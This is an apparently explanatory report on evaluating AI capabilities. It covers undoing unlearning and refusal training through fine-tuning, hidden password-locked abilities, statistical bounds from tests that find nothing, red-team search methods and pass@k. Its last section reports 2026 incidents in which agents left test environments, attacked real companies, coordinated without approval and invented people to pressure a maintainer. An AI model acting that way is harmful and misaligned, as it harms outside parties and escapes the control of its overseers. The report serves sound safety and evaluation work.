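The gap arises from whether the training steps push a weight in a consistent direction. Each step moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If all the steps push in the same direction, the weight moves about ηt in t steps. If their directions vary at random, they mostly cancel out and the weight moves only about η√t. Covering a distance D therefore takes about D/η steps in the first case and (D/η)² in the second, or 100 steps against 10,000 when D/η is 100.

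When Luo and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the behaviour disappeared about three times faster and the internal representations decayed about nine times faster. This fits the idea that training steadily pushes the model away from producing the deleted rules, while its representations of them decay only through random drift. Holding the weights close to their original values, which developers might do to protect other abilities, could also preserve the suppressed ability indefinitely.

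The researchers saw the same pattern in a model that learned English and French and then trained only on English. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its internal handling of French broke down only after that. The model recovered French immediately if it came back into the training data before the breakdown, but relearning was much harder afterwards. A developer who stops training as soon as an unwanted behaviour disappears will therefore probably stop too early to remove the ability.

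### Recovery by asking differently

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (November 2026), Proud and Fram tried to remove harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities, including geography facts and Perl programming, from public models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters.

They trained Qwen3-8B, the largest of these models, to refuse a set of geography questions, and it refused all 159 held-out test questions. They then had a weaker model suggest possible answers and asked the refusing model whether each one was correct. When the suggestions included the right answer, the refusing model chose it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. The method would not have helped someone who wanted the answers, because the weaker model's most common suggestion was right about as often. The result is still good evidence that the refusing model knew most of the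 answers.

Unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, left a similar gap. After the deepest edits, the models picked the right completion for only 47% to 60% of the facts, but asking them yes-or-no questions still revealed the right answer every time. These edits also damaged other abilities beyond the limits the researchers had set.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found one reason why facts survive unlearning. They took a Llama 2 model that had learned about 200 fictional authors and trained it to unlearn ten of them, after which it stopped giving their names. But the answers in the unlearning data all began in much the same way, and the training had mainly suppressed that opening phrase. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. When they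 reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer came back, even with the phrase supplied.

Researchers rarely know everything a model can do, so these experiments can't measure how good an elicitation method is in general. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, solved this by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore full performance without the password.

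In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues tested models whose hidden abilities were harder to bring out. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the ability of their most resistant model. Locked models are useful for showing that an elicitation method can fail, but less useful for estimating how often it fails on ordinary models, because the researchers chose how to hide the ability.

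### Recovery by a little more training

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) compared eight unlearning methods under many kinds of attack. Fine-tuning could undo the best methods of the time within 16 steps. Attacks that changed the model also gave a cautious estimate of how well prompt-only attacks would work, including ones the researchers had not yet tried. That makes fine-tuning a useful test even for a model whose users can't change its weights.

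Later methods have had mixed results. Proud and Fram tried to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B without much harm to Python, Bash or general text. They succeeded in all five runs by editing just one of the model's 36 layers. But after fine-tuning on eight examples, each edited model regained at least half of the performance it had lost.

Editing more layers was harder to control. In one run that edited all 36 layers, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% in six training steps, which left little chance to stop at a chosen point. Other runs that edited many layers often damaged the model's Bash skill before removing enough of its Perl skill. The finding about eight examples covers only one skill in one model.

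In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) tested dangerous biology knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Their unlearning method, LOCUS, looks for the parts of a model that matter most for the knowledge and changes them in directions that should affect other abilities as little as possible. They compared it with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material, and with a method that edits the model's internal representations. Then they fine-tuned each unlearned version of Qwen3-8B on 100 biology examples. The original model had scored 64.8%, and guessing would score about 25%.

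| Training steps | Gradient ascent | Representation edit | LOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 48.2% | 40.1% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 55.6% | 44.5% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

The model that had unlearned by gradient ascent recovered 85% of what it had lost in 25 steps, calculated as (61.0 − 38.9)/(64.8 − 38.9). The LOCUS model recovered 25% in the same number of steps and 76% after 100. LOCUS slowed recovery, but the model was still recovering when the test ended.

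Refusal training was even easier to reverse than unlearning in the experiments with fictional authors. Yoon and colleagues compared two refusal-training methods with two unlearning methods, then gave all the models the same fine-tuning. The refusal-trained models had stopped giving the names sooner, but they recovered almost all of them within a few steps. The unlearned models also recovered some names, but consistently fewer. Unlearning therefore seems to do more than refusal training, at least for facts like these.

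A defence can also work against one attack but fail against another. Proud and Fram trained some models to keep refusing even when an attacker altered the internal signal behind refusal. The training worked well against that attack, but eight steps of fine-tuning removed most of the refusals, just as they did in models with ordinary refusal training.

### Why some unlearning lasts

The most encouraging result comes from Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that unlearning is easy to reverse when it damages general knowledge instead of the target. For example, training a model not to say that Paris is the capital of France might weaken its understanding of what a capital is. They found that unlearning this fact disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. An attacker can then train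 the model on other capitals, which repairs the general knowledge and restores the fact about Paris.

CIR, a method for removing unwanted facts from a model, filters out the internal patterns that many texts share before it calculates each change to the weights, so that the change mainly affects what is specific to the unwanted fact. It stops as soon as the model's error on ordinary text has risen by 0.1%. Its developers used it on facts about biological and cyber threats in Llama-3.1-8B, then tried to recover the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on 80% of the facts and testing it on the other 20%. After this attack, the reduction in accuracy from CIR was over 30 times that from the best earlier method they tested.

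The ratio is large partly because so little of the earlier method's effect remained after the attack. The attack was also weaker than training directly on the tested facts would have been. Proud and Fram did not try CIR on Perl, and a programming skill may be harder to separate from related knowledge than a list of facts. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that all unlearning is shallow.

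### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

When a model starts to show an ability during fine-tuning, it may have had the ability all along, or it may have learned it from the training. To find out which, an evaluator can apply the same training to a control model that never had the ability and compare the two learning curves.

Suppose a model solves 80% of a set of problems in an obscure programming language, but only 10% after unlearning. A control model, trained the same way except that it never saw the language, also solves 10%. The developer then trains both models on the same examples. The table gives made-up results for the unlearned model and for two possible controls, one if the language is hard to learn and one if it is easy.

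| Examples | Unlearned model | Control, hard language | Control, easy language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 45% | 15% | 43% |
| 32 | 60% | 24% | 59% |
| 128 | 72% | 42% | 71% |
| 512 | 78% | 60% | 78% |

Eight examples restore 35 of the 70 percentage points that the unlearned model lost. If the language is hard, the control model gains only five points from the same examples, so about 30 of the 35 points probably come from something the unlearned model kept. If the language is easy, the control model gains 33 points, perhaps because both models know a similar language and can adapt quickly. In that case, the recovery is little evidence that the unlearned model kept anything.

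Fast learning alone is therefore weak evidence of a hidden ability. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves, for small networks, that fine-tuning can use relatively few examples to teach a pretrained network a feature it lacked, while preserving the useful features it already had. Training from scratch takes more examples as the number of features grows.

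Proud and Fram ran a control of this kind on their smallest model, using a transplant instead of fine-tuning. They erased the numbers the model used to represent a set of names, and its recall of the related facts fell to 6%. Replacing the erased numbers with ones adapted from another model raised recall to 82%. The same transplant raised recall from 3% to 60% in a reference model trained on text without those names, so the transplant itself could account for about 57 of the 76 points. The recovery alone therefore doesn't show that most of the knowledge had survived elsewhere in the model. The 57-point estimate is rough, because what a model kept and what the transplant supplied may not simply add up.

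A good control for a large model takes a lot of compute because it requires repeating the pretraining without the relevant data. Models pretrained on filtered data could sometimes serve instead. An easier option is to fine-tune on data that can't contain the answers. Yoon and colleagues trained a model on questions about other fictional authors, and it produced the forgotten names again. Those questions could not have taught the model the invented names, so it must have kept them in some form. In another experiment, a model that had unlearned facts about Harry Potter recovered about as well from meaningless filler text as from text about the books.

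Fine-tuning on data that omits the answers is weaker evidence that a model already knew them if it could work them out from related facts. Such training can also bring out knowledge that was only partly there. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model learned facts from a standard vocabulary for describing genes. Of 379 terms left out of the training, 22 changed from wrong to right, and the model had shown weak signs of knowing most of these beforehand. There is no clear answer to whether fine-tuning revealed or taught those 22, because the model needed both the partial knowledge and the training.

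Slow recovery can also mislead, because an ability that is still present can take longer to bring back than to learn from scratch. Luo and colleagues retrained their model on the full invented language and compared it with a new model. At the three higher levels of grammar, the model that had stopped using the deleted rules relearned them much faster than the new model learned them, as long as the restricted training had not gone on too long. At the lowest level it was slower, even while its internal representations of those rules were intact. A new model learns these simple rules in very few steps, but the old one must first undo the suppression. This comparison comes from a single training run.

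Recovery may also fail because the unlearning damaged a model's capacity to learn anything. Proud and Fram checked for this in one experiment by teaching their edited models eight invented facts. The edited models learned five and the original learned six, so the edited models had not lost their general ability to learn.

Without a control, even careful measurements inside a model may not show whether knowledge was removed or is still there. Das and Roy trained a simple classifier to read answers from the model's internal activity. It was right more than 76% of the time in the original model and about 31.5% of the time after LOCUS, which is close to guessing and suggests the knowledge was removed. But the model then regained three-quarters of its lost score after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Either the classifier missed knowledge that was still there, or the fine-tuning taught the model a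 good deal. Their recovery test can't show which, because it compared unlearned models with each other and with the original, but not with a model that had never learned the biology.

### The cost of reaching an ability

Knowing whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it matters a lot for explaining a model. With that knowledge, a developer can tell whether unlearning worked and whether the same method has probably left other abilities in place. It matters less for judging risk, which depends more on how easily someone can reach a dangerous level of performance.

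An evaluator can measure how much training recovery takes by choosing a score k and recording C(k), the least training that reaches it with any method tried. If a score of 60% is dangerous in the example above, C(60%) for the unlearned model is 32 examples whether the language is hard or easy, but the explanation differs. With the hard language, the control needs 512 examples, so an attacker needs 480 fewer because of what the unlearned model kept. With the easy language, the control needs barely more than 32, so leaving the language out of pretraining would have given little more protection than unlearning did.

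By this measure LOCUS was an improvement. The model that had unlearned by gradient ascent passed 58% in 25 steps or fewer, while the LOCUS model needed between 50 and 100. But anyone who can download the weights could still run 100 steps easily. Models with filtered pretraining data resisted far more, 10,000 steps, although that experiment used different models and tests. Proud and Fram accept that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model. They think the practical aim is to make recovery as difficult as possible without ruining useful skills.

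C(k) is only an upper limit on the effort needed to recover an ability, since someone may find an easier method. It also has to be measured on the version of the model that people will use. Developers often train in a precise number format and release the weights in a coarser one, and the rounding can erase small changes. In the gentlest attack that Proud and Fram ran on Perl, 82% of the recovered performance disappeared when they tested the model in the coarser format. With stronger training, nearly all of the recovered performance survived, so rounding is not a defence. Rounding can also affect unlearning. In two early runs, the model seemed to have unlearned 2.3 to 7.2 times as much before the researchers saved it in the coarser format as it had afterwards.

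The number of examples also doesn't show how much a model learns from each one. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length helps with this by measuring, in bits, how much the model absorbs. The result depends on the training procedure, so evaluators should use the same one for the narrowed model and the control. They should also score only the answer itself, so that learning the answer format doesn't count as progress. As a check, they can train on randomly shuffled answers, which should give a result near zero because there is nothing general to learn.

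The reason for a recovery still affects how hard it is, because an attacker needs dangerous material to teach a model a dangerous skill it lacks, but harmless material may be enough to bring back one it kept. Yoon and colleagues point out that a company offering fine-tuning as a service could reject training data on a forbidden topic, but would find it hard to spot innocent questions that merely have the same form as the forgotten ones. A customer could even bring an ability back by accident.

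## What a search that finds nothing shows

Fine-tuning can bring back an ability that a model has stopped showing, but evaluators usually start by testing an agent as it is, and they often find no sign of the most dangerous abilities. How much this null result shows depends on the tests' coverage, which can differ greatly from the agent's. Suppose a robot's skills can reach 90 of a room's 100 squares, but its evaluators watch only short runs that enter 20 of them. The agent's coverage is 90% and the tests' is 20%. If nothing bad happens, the evaluators have evidence about those 20 squares but none about the other 70 that the robot can reach.

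### No harmful event in 1,000 trials

Suppose evaluators run the kitchen robot 1,000 times, in conditions drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and it never hurts anyone. If each run independently has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of 1,000 harmless runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty such 1,000-run tests would end without harm, so 0.3% is the 95% upper bound on p. At that bound, the robot would still cause harm about 3,000 times in a million uses.

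The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. The evaluators would need three million harmless runs to bring it down to one in a million. The bound is much higher for small tests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives exact bounds of 13.9% after no events in 20 trials and 5.4% after none in 54.

A bound can't be calculated without the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits AI developers' reports, notes that a bare "0%" doesn't even establish that there were no events, since the figure may be rounded. The trials also have to be independent draws from the conditions of interest. A thousand attempts at one task give a bound for that task, but not for the thousands of other tasks users will bring.

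Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harm should change our beliefs about a model's harm rate. If we are unsure whether the rate is 1% or 0.5%, then 520 prompts without harm, the size of a well-known public test, raise the odds in favour of the lower rate by a factor of 14. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.3, and for rates a hundred times smaller than those, the odds barely change. Tests of this size are therefore useful for assessing common harms, but they provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

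Skilled red-teaming can provide stronger evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both, its failure is no evidence of safety. Red teams rarely know these two rates. They could estimate the success rate against dangerous models by attacking models with deliberately hidden abilities, such as the password-locked ones, though abilities may be hidden differently in real models.

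### The chance of seeing something new

The 0.3% bound applies to an event that evaluators have defined in advance. To estimate how often an agent will do something they haven't seen before, they can use the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. They sort the trials by type of behaviour, count the types that appeared exactly once, and divide by the number of trials. If 12 types appeared exactly once in 1,000 trials, the chance that the next trial shows a new type is about 1.2%. This works because the number of types seen only once is a guide to how many similarly rare types haven't appeared yet.

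Ecologists use such estimates for undiscovered species, and Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied them to software testing. He tested an image-reading library with AFL, a program that makes random changes to input files, and treated each path through the library's code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day it was about 0.8 in a million. AFL had not found a crash by then, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so the chance that the next input would cause one was at most about 0.8 in a million.

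Böhme notes that these claims hold only for the inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files and its rules for changing them. An attacker can write a file that AFL would never produce.

The estimate can also be far from the true value in a small sample. With 1,000 trials, a guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts the estimate within about 16 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence, so the true value behind the 1.2% estimate could be as high as 17%. The guarantee is this loose because it has to hold for any distribution of behaviours, and errors are usually much smaller. Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate in tests on six programs.

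Developers also tend to look at results as they come in and stop when the numbers look good, which invalidates a bound calculated for a fixed number of trials. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. At first, the chance that a session would show a new type of failure was around 15%. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance was below 10%.

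These figures depend on how finely evaluators divide failures into types. They don't reflect how serious a failure is, since a misspelt comment and a deleted database each count as one type. Li and colleagues accept that no sampling method can put an upper limit on the expected damage if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited harm.

### Forecasting from near misses

A count of harmful outputs does not distinguish a prompt that almost worked from one that had no chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead measured the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer. Even prompts that a model almost always refuses can have a small probability of working. The most dangerous prompts in a small sample help predict the most dangerous ones in a larger sample.

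In their model, the logarithm of the highest probability of harm from any one prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹, or one in ten, for 100,000. An evaluator who had tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harm.

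When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, about a third of the forecasts were too low. They checked the method only up to samples about a thousand times larger than the original, because creating a realistic sample of billions of prompts would have cost too much.

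### Why the estimates don't carry over to a changed agent

All of these methods use trials of one version of an agent. If its developers narrowed the agent before the trials, the results don't put a limit on what it might do after fine-tuning or with new tools. For example, Proud and Fram's model refused 159 times out of 159, which implies, by the calculation above, that it would answer at most about 1.9% of similar questions. That bound is reasonable for the model they tested, but useless for a version that anybody could make from it with a little fine-tuning.

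Kaur similarly argues that a test that finds no instance of a certain harmful output, however many prompts it includes, is almost no evidence that every method of producing it would fail. A model that can produce the output but rarely does would probably pass the same test. A single reproducible instance is strong evidence that some method works.

Evaluators can sometimes correct for a difference between test conditions and real use by reweighting the trials. If the robot handles a knife in 5% of tests but will do so in 20% of real uses, each knife trial should count four times. The weight is P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of situation x in use and Q(x) is its probability in the tests. If the tests never include a knife, Q is zero and no weight can make up for the missing trials. Li and colleagues therefore require the ratio to be known and stay below a fixed limit.

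Evaluators can fix this gap by putting a knife in some of the tests. They can't do the same for a behaviour that the narrowed agent doesn't produce, because the agent chooses its own behaviour. Suppose refusal training has cut the probability of a harmful answer to one in a billion, and fine-tuning would raise it to 10%. To estimate the rate after fine-tuning from the original tests, evaluators would have to count each harmful answer 100 million times, but 1,000 trials would almost certainly contain none. They would also need to know the 10% already, which is what they are trying to find out.

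Forecasting from near misses may detect a suppressed ability, since it can pick up very unlikely answers. But Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Their method also can't detect an ability that the agent would gain only from further training.

### Searching for variety

A red team can search for harmful behaviour instead of sampling typical use, but a search that only tries to maximise harm tends to get stuck. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a single score for harmfulness can keep selecting one family of attacks that works well. A red team might then report 500 successful attacks that are all versions of the same trick, yet know little about the rest of the model's behaviour.

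*Quality-diversity search* looks for solutions that are both good and different from each other. A common method, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best example found so far in each cell. It starts with random examples and then repeats these steps:

1. Pick an example from the grid at random.
2. Change it slightly.
3. Score the new version and work out which cell it belongs in.
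4. Keep it if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the example already there.

A mediocre example can survive if nothing better exists in its cell, and may later lead to something good in a neighbouring one.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) uses MAP-Elites to find prompts that make language models misbehave. It also found hundreds of effective prompts in question answering and hundreds in cybersecurity. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains models to write varied attacks, which it places in a grid of risk categories and attack styles. It measures coverage as the share of cells that contain a prompt, and its quality-diversity score is the sum of the toxicity of the best answer in each cell.

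Coverage and toxicity scores are most useful to an evaluator together. Ten risk categories and ten styles make 100 cells, so a search that fills 95 of them has 95% coverage. If every filled cell has a high toxicity score, the model is vulnerable to almost every combination of category and style. If every score is close to zero, the search tried 95 combinations and none worked, which is a much more informative null result than 500 failures of one trick. An empty cell is harder to interpret, because the search may never have produced a prompt of that kind.

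Someone still has to choose the grid. If its rows are violence, fraud and self-harm, a full grid provides no evidence about sabotage. The cells can also be too broad. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), which sorts tests of language models into 91 subskills, found that a field can look well covered when most studies test only one subskill. Similarly, a cell for "hacking" might contain only attempts to guess passwords.

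*Incremental Speciation* groups prompts by how compatible their texts are instead of using a grid, and uses these groups to decide which prompts to combine into new ones. Like a grid, this requires choosing which differences matter. Prompts with very different wording can exploit the same weakness, and an agent can do very different things when given similar prompts.

### A model that proposes tasks for another

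A language model can also decide what to test. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune call the model that proposes tasks the scientist and the model it tests the subject. Their method, ACD, starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist sees a random selection from the archive and writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions and a way to score the answers. The scientist checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty. ACD then finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards its proposal if it isn't "interestingly new" compared with them. Finally, the subject attempts the remaining tasks several times, and ACD records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

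In the main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled both roles for 5,000 rounds. It produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each, and these fell into 25 groups. The model solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three sums in a row. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scores, though less often on the hardest tasks, where accurate scores matter most to an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities.

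The search was far from finished after 5,000 rounds, when about a fifth of proposals were still new. When the researchers then made Claude 3.5 Sonnet the scientist and kept GPT-4o as the subject, the number of new tasks more than doubled, to 2,873 in 46 groups. Many combined distant fields, such as quantum physics and biology. The list of tasks ACD finds therefore depends heavily on the scientist, and evaluators can't treat it as a complete list of what the subject can do. The researchers recommend using several scientists.

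ACD replaces a fixed grid with the scientist model's judgement of what is interesting and new. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a later method that evolves tasks and models together. It also relies on a model's judgement, instructing the model to propose tasks that test new capabilities in new settings but letting it decide what qualifies. If developers have trained the scientist model to avoid dangerous topics, it may never propose the tasks that matter most for safety. ACD could also mistake a subject model's trained refusals for weaknesses.

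### Many attempts at the same task

An evaluator can also give an agent many attempts at each task. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of success at each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). The number of attempts therefore has to be reported with the result. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, models got 30 attempts at each challenge in an Anthropic report, and between 5 and 30, depending on the challenge, in a report on Google's Gemini. A model with a 2% chance at each attempt would pass a challenge about 10% of the time with 5 attempts and 45% of the time with 30.

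Researchers also use pass@k to study whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. This matters for safety testing because training that makes a model better on average might also make some of its abilities harder to find.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that led the trained models to correct answers.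 They concluded that this kind of training had not taught the models new reasoning, and had often reduced the range of problems they could solve.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an exception, a project called ProRL. Longer training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, but the model stopped improving on other tasks.

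By late 2026, much of the research had moved from whether reinforcement learning can add abilities to when it does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed a model with 7 billion parameters through 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the model's average pass@1 on two hard tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model also learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but these gains were smaller than the losses.

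Some of those gains may be luck, since a model that fails 256 times could still have about a 1% chance of success at each attempt. A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is stronger evidence. They trained the model only on problems where it had failed all eight practice attempts, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Ordinary training focuses mostly on problems that the model can already solve, which makes the model's most common solutions even more likely and the others less likely.

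*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains the conflicting results in a similar way. Training on hard problems can extend what a model can do, but it also makes the model forget easier ones. The gains show in subjects where the base model was weak and had little to forget, but forgetting can hide them in subjects where it was already strong. The starting model and outside guidance also affect the result. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied to a partly pretrained model, but slightly lowered it when the model had first been trained on worked solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), adding guidance from a teacher on problems near the limit of the model's ability raised pass@256 above the base model's level.

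Some researchers doubt that the training adds abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that it changed a model's final outputs but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without outside help, ordinary reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. The evidence now favours the view that ordinary training often narrows what a model shows in familiar subjects, but can add abilities when it concentrates on problems the model can't yet solve. Much of this evidence comes from small models and maths problems, so it is a weak guide to how the largest models respond to much longer training.

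In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) investigated what happens to the solutions that a trained model stops producing. They used a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so they could measure the share that a model found in 320 attempts. The table follows one 3-billion-parameter model through training.

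| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The model's range of solutions grew at first, partly because the untrained model rarely wrote its answers in a valid format, and then shrank by two-thirds. Whether training widened or narrowed that range therefore depends on which earlier stage we compare with the final one.

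Most of the missing solutions were ones the model no longer began. Zhou and Li took puzzle openings that the trained model rarely chose and supplied only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The share of attempts that reached a correct solution from that start rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. Blending some of the final model's layers with those from step 50 also increased the share of solutions found by 37%, without lowering pass@1. An evaluator who counted only the final model's attempts would have missed solutions that it could still complete with a two-symbol hint.

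## Harm done while searching for dangerous abilities

Evaluators are more likely to find a dangerous ability if they give an agent hundreds of attempts, hard tasks and extra training, but the search can itself do harm. In 2026, language-model agents attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skill. If the kitchen robot practises with a real knife, it may cut someone in the room. Fine-tuning it on demonstrations of stabbing, to see how quickly it learns, also gives it that ability. A robot that explores during training keeps what it learns, including any bad habit that happened to earn a reward. Restricting exploration avoids much of this harm.

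### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were attempting ExploitGym, the test of exploiting known software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left out the filters that normally block hacking.

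The environment had no direct internet access but included a service for installing software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, reached the internet through it and searched for the test's answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments took part in unapproved communication over one week. Most of them already had an answer that would have counted as correct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many wrongly thought that the scoring program also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face without improving their scores.

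The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs, including six in which agents broke into the real systems of three organisations. The agents' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional company's computer. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and agents attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems.

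That search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The July count of three had depended on which transcripts Anthropic searched, just as a count of an agent's abilities depends on which tests it is given.

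The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about a fifth of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

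In July, Anthropic judged its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

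Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would have done much less damage after the same mistake. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

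### Safeguards are off when containment matters most

All three organisations had switched off safeguards on purpose. A filter that blocks a model's attempts hides what it can do, but the same filter would have blocked an attack on a real company. Without it, little prevents harm except the isolation of the test environment and the model's own restraint. Anthropic accepts that testing this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

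More thorough elicitation can remove more of a model's restraint. The models in Anthropic's first three incidents still had their safety training, which a helpful-only version would have lacked.

Hard tasks and long attempts help evaluators find the limit of an ability, but they also give an agent more reason and time to look for a way round the rules. OpenAI had never seen any of its models solve 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, just over a fifth of the test. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their improvised message board. Most of the agents that drove the incident were also using a very large amount of reasoning. AISI found that some of its prompts had wrongly led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although other agents misbehaved when they had everything they needed.

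The risk also grows as models improve, even if the test stays the same. An agent that can barely hack does little damage with open internet access. AISI had judged such access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Evaluators learn how well a new model can hack by running the test, so they have to choose the containment before they know how strong it needs to be.

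### More dangerous models and data

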